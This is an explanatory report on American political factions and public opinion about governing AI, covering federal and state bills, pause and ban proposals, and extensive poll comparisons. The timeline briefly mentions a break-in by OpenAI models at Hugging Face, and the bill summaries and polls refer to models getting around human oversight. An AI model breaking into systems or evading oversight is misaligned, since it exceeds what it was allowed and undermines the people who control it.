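# Public and movement attitudes to governing AI, including opposition to any control

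## What is the dispute about, and who takes part?

AI governance means the laws, standards, agreements and company rules that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The political dispute is over how much of it there should be. Some groups want governments to halt all work on more capable systems, while some investors and engineers want the state to keep out of that work. Few people outside research circles and web forums took much interest until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The dispute has since reached Congress, US state legislatures and the November 2026 ballot. Other countries have similar disputes, but most of the polling and campaign money is American.

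### Building models and using them

Rules on building AI apply to the company that trains a model and can cover testing, publication or the training itself. Rules on use apply to whoever uses the finished model, such as an employer who screens job applicants with it or a firm that offers a chatbot to children.

American legislators are fighting over the difference between regulating how AI is developed and regulating how it is used. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but would not affect state laws on use or deployment. It would override California's law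 requiring developers to post summaries of their training data. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Obernolte's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin promoted this split, saying it would set one national standard for how companies develop models while still letting states and parents protect children.

Lawyers call this kind of override preemption, meaning that a federal law or order stops states from making their own rules. It can set a ceiling, so that no state may go further than the federal law, or a floor, so that states may be stricter but not laxer. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the June draft would impose a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan has since shifted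 to supporting a floor for the FRONTIER Act, a later bill from the same pair. In December 2025, President Trump tried to override state AI laws without new legislation, through an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over them. As of late November 2026, Congress had not enacted any of this.

The argument centres on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The June draft placed its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before.

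Many of the labs' best models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's own service. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Fable 5 was suspended for several weeks to comply with US export controls. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn from users this way, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters (the weights). The Chinese lab DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Copies are now on private machines around the world, and neither DeepSeek nor any government can recall them.

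### From disclosure to a ban

The mildest control on building AI is disclosure, which lets companies train what they like provided they tell the public or a regulator about it. Under the June draft, large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk". The sponsors defined that as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to explain how they guard unreleased weights and manage the risk that a model gets around human oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier safety laws with similar transparency duties.

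Required testing goes further, because someone outside the company examines the model. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to make testing compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require any developer above a set threshold of computing power to submit its models to a Department of Energy programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that released a model anyway would face a fine of $1 million a day, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", worrying, in effect, that compulsory testing would become a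 licensing requirement.

Under licensing, a company needs an authority's approval before it releases a model or, in stricter versions, before it trains one. OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2026 the Trump administration arrived at something similar without a statute. Nolan reported that, besides the suspension of Fable 5, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a "de facto AI model licensing system". It objects mostly to the lack of procedure, and wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosures and access to the courts.

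Limits on releasing weights would let a company build and sell a model but not publish its weights for download. These limits must apply before release, because published weights cannot be recalled. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights, which 235 companies signed. Anthropic did not sign, though it says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

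Pacing means agreeing to limit the speed of frontier development, without necessarily halting it. Four days after the Microsoft letter, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures according to Willison. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan. The signers turned to government because a lab that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

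A pause stops the training of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk signed the letter, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not.

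A ban, unlike a pause, has no end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote in *Time* magazine in response to the pause letter that six months was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down".

This ordering is rough, and some proposals fit in more than one place. In July 2026, two House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That action could be as severe as a ban for the model, while other frontier developers would only need to keep a working off switch. A town's refusal to host a data centre is also hard to place, because it sets no rule about models, but enough refusals would slow training.

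### Six factions, by one count

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute in the United States, sorts the participants into six camps.

The tech right consists of venture capitalists and technology executives, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They expect AI to bring abundance, think regulation entrenches established companies and helps China, and want one federal law to preempt state laws. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, this camp has absorbed much of the spirit of accelerationism (e/acc), the view that companies should develop AI as fast as possible with little or no state control.

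People in the AI safety camp believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules on frontier labs now, but there is some friction among them. Anthropic gave $40 million to the camp's main political nonprofit, yet Yudkowsky's allies, who want development stopped, consider the company hypocritical for building the technology it warns about.

AI ethics grew out of research in the mid-2010s on bias in facial recognition and in software for prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied such bias at Google until 2020, is a leading figure. This camp cares about harms AI already causes, and many in it resent the attention given to speculative catastrophes.

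AI populists start from the question of who holds power. Gage writes in *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, that most people are open to the technology but not to the "tech oligarchy" that comes with it. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors pay for the campaigns. The main popular cause is a moratorium on data centres, although some AI populists think it is the wrong one to pursue.

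MAGA populists (from President Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again") are the part of his base that distrusts large technology companies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, is the loudest of them. The populists fear for American jobs, families and local communities, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, and tend to favour limits on minors' access to chatbots or on data centre construction.

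Pragmatists, in Gage's words, "shape bill text, not campaigns". Obernolte and Trahan seem to fit this group. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) also uses the word pragmatists for legislators of both parties who want to strengthen American leadership in AI and speed up its adoption.

The camps use the same words to mean different things. "Safety" is about extinction for the AI safety camp, discrimination for AI ethics and children for MAGA populists. People on the tech right see it as a cover for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The camps also don't divide along party lines. Justen recounts that when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, Bannon and Hawley were on the same side as the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth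 Warren.

This is one organisation's scheme, and others group the participants differently. The Center for Data Innovation sees two possible coalitions in Congress, populist and pragmatic. *AI discourse analyzed*, a study of about 400,000 tweets from some 740 accounts, found five groups. Two of them don't clearly fit any of Gage's six. These are advocates of open-source AI and sceptics who doubt that current methods lead where the labs say. Justen, who works for a journalism organisation supported by a major funder of AI safety, leaves out three other groups because they never formed a camp. They are academic AI researchers, China hawks, and people who agree with the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a transformative but normal technology, like electricity.

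Companies fit the scheme worst. OpenAI's Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the tech right's campaign network, while the company's chief scientist signed the pacing statement. In September 2026 another OpenAI employee was the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC of the AI populists (a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates). Unions are also split. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, while the American Federation of Teachers helps to fund Guardrails Alliance. The scheme covers activists, donors and officials, so most people who answer opinion polls presumably belong to no faction.

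### The main events so far

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a six-month pause
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction
- October 2023: Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"
- July 2025: the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws
- December 2025: Trump's executive order against state AI laws
- March 2026: the White House's proposals for a national AI law
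- June 2026: Trump's order on voluntary reviews of frontier models, and the Great American AI Act draft
- Summer 2026: the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5
- July 2026: the break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the AI Kill Switch bill
- Late July 2026: the open-weights letter and "Pacing the Frontier"
- November 2026: the US midterm elections and local votes on data centres

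### Feelings, wishes and priorities

How people feel about AI, what rules they want and how much they care are separate matters, but commentators often cite a poll on one as evidence about another. A person can dread AI and still expect government to make things worse, or enjoy using a chatbot every day and want the company that built it to need a licence. People with either view may forget about AI when rent or petrol goes up. Pollsters use the term salience for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues.

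Two American figures in Gage's guide show how easily the three are confused. In an Annenberg survey of 1,320 people in June and July 2026, 61% of voters opposed a data centre near where they live and 14% supported one. That result is about local land use and doesn't show whether the same voters want anyone to stop training models. In NBC's exit poll that November, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This measures how much the issue mattered to voters but doesn't separate their reasons. People who were angry about an electricity bill, afraid of extinction or in favour of building the data centre could all have given the same answer.

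## How does the public feel about AI?

More Americans feel negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers a pollster offers. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data, a research site linked to Oxford University. The pollsters recruited people at random, by phone or mostly by post, and weighted the results to match the adult population. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for online because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan pollster, asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

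In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. A month earlier, Gallup and Bentley University asked 3,270 adults whether AI does more harm or more good. 39% said more harm, 9% said more good, and 52% said equal amounts. Quinnipiac University, which phoned 1,397 adults in March, did not offer "equal amounts" as an answer, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good.

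Gallup's and Quinnipiac's questions are similar enough to compare. In Quinnipiac's survey, which had no middle answer, the negative share is 16 points higher and the positive share is 25 points higher. If the two samples held roughly the same views, more of Gallup's middle group leaned towards "good" than towards "harm". This comparison is rough because one survey was online and the other by phone. Quoting the 9% as if everyone else were hostile would therefore be a mistake, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in both surveys.

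People who pick the middle answer aren't necessarily indifferent, since someone can rate both the benefits and the risks of AI highly. For this reason, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measures perceived benefits and risks on separate scales. Strong feelings are mostly negative. When Ipsos polled 2,545 Americans for ABC News and the Washington Post in October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

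In contrast to the other polls, Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that surveys opinion about business, found in April that 70% of the American public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% the previous autumn. In February, only 16% had told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on society over 20 years. Pew also offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" as answers, which must explain some of the difference. But Quinnipiac offered no middle answer and still got a negative majority, so the Just Capital figure looks like an outlier.

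### Was 2026 the year Americans turned against AI?

Several headlines in 2026 suggested that public attitudes to AI were worsening. Semafor reported that Americans "are turning more negative" after two years of improving attitudes. In August, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* that scepticism had "just crossed a symbolic threshold for the first time".

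Pew's yearly results are different. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) includes the full series, with a breakdown by age. All figures are percentages of US adults.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
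| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Public concern rose most between 2022 and 2023, while ChatGPT was spreading. The share of people who answered "more concerned" rose from 38% to 52%, and it was 52% again in 2026.

Semafor was citing the Bentley-Gallup series, in which the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 (Bentley-Gallup, 2025), then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The eight-point rise in a year is too large to be sampling error, but it only returned the share to about its 2023 level. Semafor's headline and Pew's flat trend can therefore both be right.

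Pew's polling barely showed the improvement in attitudes toward AI in 2024 and 2025. Its figure for "more concerned" fell by only two points, which could be noise in a sample of this size. The wording of the question may explain why Pew found so little change. Gallup asks people to judge what AI does, while Pew asks how AI's growing presence in daily life makes them feel. Someone could think the harm and the good balance out and still feel more uneasy than excited.

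The totals also hide opposite trends among younger and older adults. In Pew's data, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Similarly, in the Bentley-Gallup data, the share of under-30s who saw more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 while the national figure fell by nine points, so the decline must have come entirely from older adults. By 2026 the figure for under-30s was 47%.

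Tangermann's threshold therefore fits young adults, a majority of whom were more concerned than excited for the first time, but not the public as a whole, which had already passed 50% in 2023. McClain and Park don't explain why people aged 50 to 64 have become less concerned, and journalists have mostly ignored them.

### Too fast, say most people in both parties

Pollsters get more consistent answers when they ask about the speed of AI development. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew had asked 5,119 adults much the same question in February, and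 *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly. Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. This option seems to have drawn people away from "too slowly" and "about right" but not from "too quickly", which suggests that people who think AI is developing too quickly hold that view firmly.

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly". A few years ago Republicans were more worried than Democrats. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited, and the parties were level in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap is wider for strong worry. In an Economist/YouGov poll that September,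 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The change of president in January 2025 may have contributed to these shifts, as some people's answers probably depend partly on who is in charge. If so, the party gap could reverse again after a future election.

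### Jobs first, then a long list

Job loss is the most widespread fear that pollsters regularly ask about. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, Berkowitz (2026) describes a public that expects AI to bring economic growth but not jobs. In October 2026, the polling firm CivicScience surveyed over 7,300 adults for Axios and combined their answers into an index in which low scores are negative. The overall score was 42 out of 100.

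Many people also seem to fear for other people's jobs more than for their own. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) found that Americans are among the most pessimistic about the job market, but American workers are less likely than workers worldwide to think AI will replace them. Pew found a similar difference in February, when 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one.

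Fear for human survival is also common, at least when pollsters ask about it. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser's conclusion that most Americans believe there is such a risk is fair, but "could potentially" covers even a small risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly answer "somewhat concerned", and so could someone who had never thought about it before the call.

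Similar shares of people have more everyday worries about AI. In February, 71% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% said more secure. In medicine, people's comfort with AI depends on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. But people were generally open to AI doing administrative work or translating for patients. About three in ten thought it could improve access to care. Women are warier than men of AI in medicine. In 2024, 54% of men and 34% of women told Pew they expected AI to benefit medical care over the next 20 years.

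### More use, no more approval

Americans' concern about AI has barely changed as more of them have started using chatbots. The share who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues report, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Over the same two years, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. About a quarter of adults now use a chatbot every day. Chatbots improve their productivity, said 30% of all adults, or about six in ten users, while 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it.

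*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey in which the people who used AI most also tended to trust it more and feel better about it. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that nobody knows whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or whether people who already trust it are more willing to use it. The American trend suggests that use doesn't have a strong effect on attitudes, since approval did not rise when use rose by 16 points. But something else, such as a year of alarming news, may have cancelled out the effect.

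People who use AI more don't always like it more, and young adults are the clearest example. People under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), but 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those over 50. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots but are as likely to say the tools hurt their creativity as help it.

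Concern about jobs is the obvious possible explanation for the change in young people's views of AI. In 2024, 61% of under-30s told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs. By 2026, 73% did, a bigger rise than in any other age group. Gallup found that the share of the same age group who thought AI would reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share who thought it would add jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Many people this age are looking for their first or second job. The two changes happened at about the same time, but group totals don't show whether the people who came to expect job losses are the same people whose views of AI changed.

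### Is it only the West?

Americans are unusually negative about AI by world standards. Across the 32 countries in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people are almost evenly split between excitement and nervousness about products that use AI, and many feel both. People in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited and more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks. In Britain, 62% are nervous, against an average of 50%, and only 29% are excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos groups the United States with Britain, Canada and Australia as a worried "Anglosphere".

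Gallup's survey with Microsoft will eventually cover 140 countries and had results from 37 by September 2026. Most people felt good about AI and expected it to help their country, but Gallup also found high levels of worry in the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. It calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in these countries also use AI a lot. Gallup's Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

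Negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones in only three places, the United States, Egypt and Palestine. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, interviewing 28,333 adults outside the US between January and April, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Australia, Italy, Greece and Brazil, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. The median across all 25 countries was 34%.

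Brazil's place in these rankings changes with the question. It was among the most worried countries in Pew's survey, but GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 poll in which Brazilians were among the most optimistic, after Nigerians, Vietnamese and Indians. That poll asked whether AI would make society better or worse, and a Brazilian could expect AI to improve society and still be nervous about encountering it every day. Lau and Nugroho (2026) point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that awareness of AI varies so much between countries that a question clear in one may confuse people in another. Small differences between countries therefore mean little, though the gap between the United States and Nigeria, for example, is probably too consistent to be an accident of wording.

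Pollsters have offered several explanations for that gap, and the economic one has the most data behind it. The countries most excited about AI tend to be those where people think it will help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Americans are at the other end of this pattern. In the 2026 survey, they were the most likely of all to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. But people who like AI will probably also say it is good for the economy, so the two questions may partly measure the same attitude. Americans' pessimism in the Ipsos survey also seems to conflict with the CivicScience finding that they expect growth. Perhaps, when Ipsos asks about "the economy", Americans think of their jobs and bills instead of national output.

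Ipsos blames distrust, saying that AI feeds an existing American belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Ipsos did not test this interpretation. Americans distrusted the economic system well before 2022, so distrust might explain why they are more negative about AI than people elsewhere, but not why concern rose by 14 points in a year.

Diego-Rosell suggests that people in places with a lot of stress may carry that mood over to AI. This is easy to believe of Palestine, which is at war. He acknowledges that Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else. Gault adds that Americans have recently heard company insiders warn that AI could end all life on Earth. Warnings from 2026 can't explain a level of concern that Pew had already measured in 2023, although they might have kept it high.

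### Experts are more hopeful, and expect more disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the American public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest survey to put the same questions to specialists and the public, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The gap between experts and the public was wider on problem-solving, with 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public thinking AI would make people better at it. About two thirds of both experts and the public expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships.

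Pew found a much larger gap when it surveyed over 5,000 members of the public and over 1,000 published AI researchers in 2024. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect over 20 years. The experts' figure is almost the same in both surveys, so nearly all the difference comes from the public's answers. The public probably didn't become that much more optimistic between the surveys, since Pew's figure for a positive effect on society was still 16% in February 2026. The institute's public panel was reweighted to match the population, but it consists largely of engaged people who had taken part in earlier research, and they may be more comfortable with technology than the average American. Pew's 39-point gap is probably more accurate for the general public, though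 some of it comes from the answer options.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's next round, however, experts saw more danger than the public did. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the institute asked in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause, by 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%.

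These answers are compatible if experts expect AI to matter more than the public does, because someone who expects a bigger change can expect both larger benefits and worse accidents. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8, experts placed AI in 2040 at 8.06 on average and the public placed it at 7.25. The public's pessimism therefore doesn't seem to come from a belief that AI will be especially powerful.

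Experts also have careers in the field, and people who thought AI would do harm were presumably less likely to go into it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) raises this conflict of interest over training data. Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, in 2025. They found that 31% of the practitioners thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages are rough, but sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide.

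## What rules does the public want, and how firm are its answers?

Almost every pollster who asks finds that most Americans want more regulation of AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. In it, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. When Annenberg surveyed most of the same people again that summer, the results were almost the same, at 68%, 22% and 8%.

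Pollsters on both the left and the right find majority support for regulating AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive pollster Navigator Research, found in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. On the right, Rasmussen Reports' *Regulate Artificial Intelligence, Most Voters Say* found that 61% of likely voters think the government needs to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

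Even people who like AI often want more rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be "very positive" said the government had done too little, and Navigator found that 57% of people who love the technology want more regulation. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

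One poll found clearly fewer people who think AI has too little regulation than the rest did. In June 2026, The Center Square (2026), a right-leaning news service, put the share at 53% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, compared with 80% and 58% in Annenberg's poll from almost the same weeks. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents said they weren't sure, so the gap may exist because The Center Square made it easier not to take a side.

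Polls also differ on age. The Center Square found that 55% of people over 65 but only 37% of those under 30 said "too little". In the Fox News poll, older voters were also more likely to call regulation urgent (84% against 69%). Annenberg found no clear difference, with 70% of the oldest group and 74% of the youngest saying "too little". Worry about AI has risen fastest among young adults, but they don't clearly want more rules than older adults do.

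### How many people want no rules?

Few pollsters ask directly whether AI should have no rules at all, so support for that view has to be estimated from related questions. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 97% agreed AI safety and security should be subject to rules in a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in technology. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and 8% chose no regulation. In The Center Square's *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*, 13% of registered voters opposed regulating the industry but wanted government help for workers who lost their jobs to AI. Another 7% wanted neither regulation nor extra help.

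| Pollster | Answer nearest to "no rules" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Did not agree that AI safety and security need rules | 3% |
| AI Policy Institute | No regulation, against mandatory standards | 8% |
| Annenberg | The government has done too much | 8% |
| Navigator Research | Wants less regulation | 12% |
| The Center Square | The industry should not be regulated | 20% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Leave AI to the free market | 25% |

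The shares are lowest where the question was about safety and highest where it gave people a reason to leave the industry alone. Rasmussen's respondents could choose to "let the free market decide", a principle many conservatives apply to many issues besides AI. None of the answers exactly measures opposition to any regulation. Someone who wants less regulation may still want some, and some of the people who told Annenberg that the government had done "about the right amount" may be content because Congress has done so little.

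Probably 5–10% of American adults oppose any rules on AI, and perhaps another 10–15% lean that way when a pollster puts the free-market case to them. Even the highest figure in the table, from a Rasmussen poll, is well below the 61% who chose regulation in that poll.

### Standards, a ban or nothing

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey is more useful than most because it used forced-choice questions, in which respondents pick between stated policies instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. The institute campaigns for regulation. Its *New Polling* (2026) release, based on voters in contested congressional races, quotes an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, saying "we need AI legislation now".

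The institute described three policies and offered them in pairs. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the companies that make the models would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people using AI to create bioweapons and to stop AI evading human control. The "ban", which most people would call a pause, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research showed they would be safe.

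Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. When the only choices were the ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. Campaigners could therefore cite the same survey as showing either 63% or 21% support for a ban. The institute interprets the 63% more as opposition to having no rules than as support for a ban. That seems right, since most of those people must have preferred standards when that was an option. The result still suggests that a majority would accept a ban as second best.

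The wording of the 78–8 question favored standards. The AI Policy Institute says most of its forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection, but the full question text in its *AI Toplines* (2026) includes no objection to standards for this item. The question did not mention innovation or China, while its description of standards mentioned bioweapons. When the institute asked about single proposals, it did give arguments from both sides. Support was then 71% to 13% for a bill requiring safety tests before release, 65% to 19% for a formal review process and 59% to 23% for government testing on national security risks. Those are still large majorities, and they are probably a better guide than the 78%.

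The questions about data centres gave a similar pattern. When the choice was between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and no data centre, 57% chose no data centre and 21% chose the unregulated one. When the data centre came with safeguards, the share choosing no data centre fell to 38%, and 47% accepted the data centre. But the safeguards included retraining for workers as well as safety requirements, so the 19-point drop doesn't show that people were thinking about dangerous models.

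The institute also writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with safeguards, but the only alternative that question offered was a data centre without safeguards. When people could refuse a data centre altogether, 44% of Democrats accepted one and 44% refused, while 54% of Republicans accepted.

Support for a data centre also falls as the question places it closer to home. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* shows this by comparing three pollsters who asked about a data centre "in their area", "in their community" and "within 10 miles of your home". Opinion itself has also shifted. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months between two 2026 polls that asked the same question.

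### What the margin of error can and can't show

The AI Policy Institute's sample is a good one on which to work out how large a difference has to be before it means anything. With a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a share near one half is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

For 1,007 people this comes to 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points. The institute reports ±4.2 points. Its margin is wider because it weighted the sample, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the total would match the electorate, and uneven weights make the result less precise. Putting 0.042 into the formula and solving for *n* gives

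0.25 × (1.96 / 0.042)² ≈ 545

So the 1,007 interviews are worth about as much as a random sample of 545 people.

Chance alone is very unlikely to have produced the 19-point drop in support for banning a data centre. If half of the sample had answered each version of the question, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 8 points.

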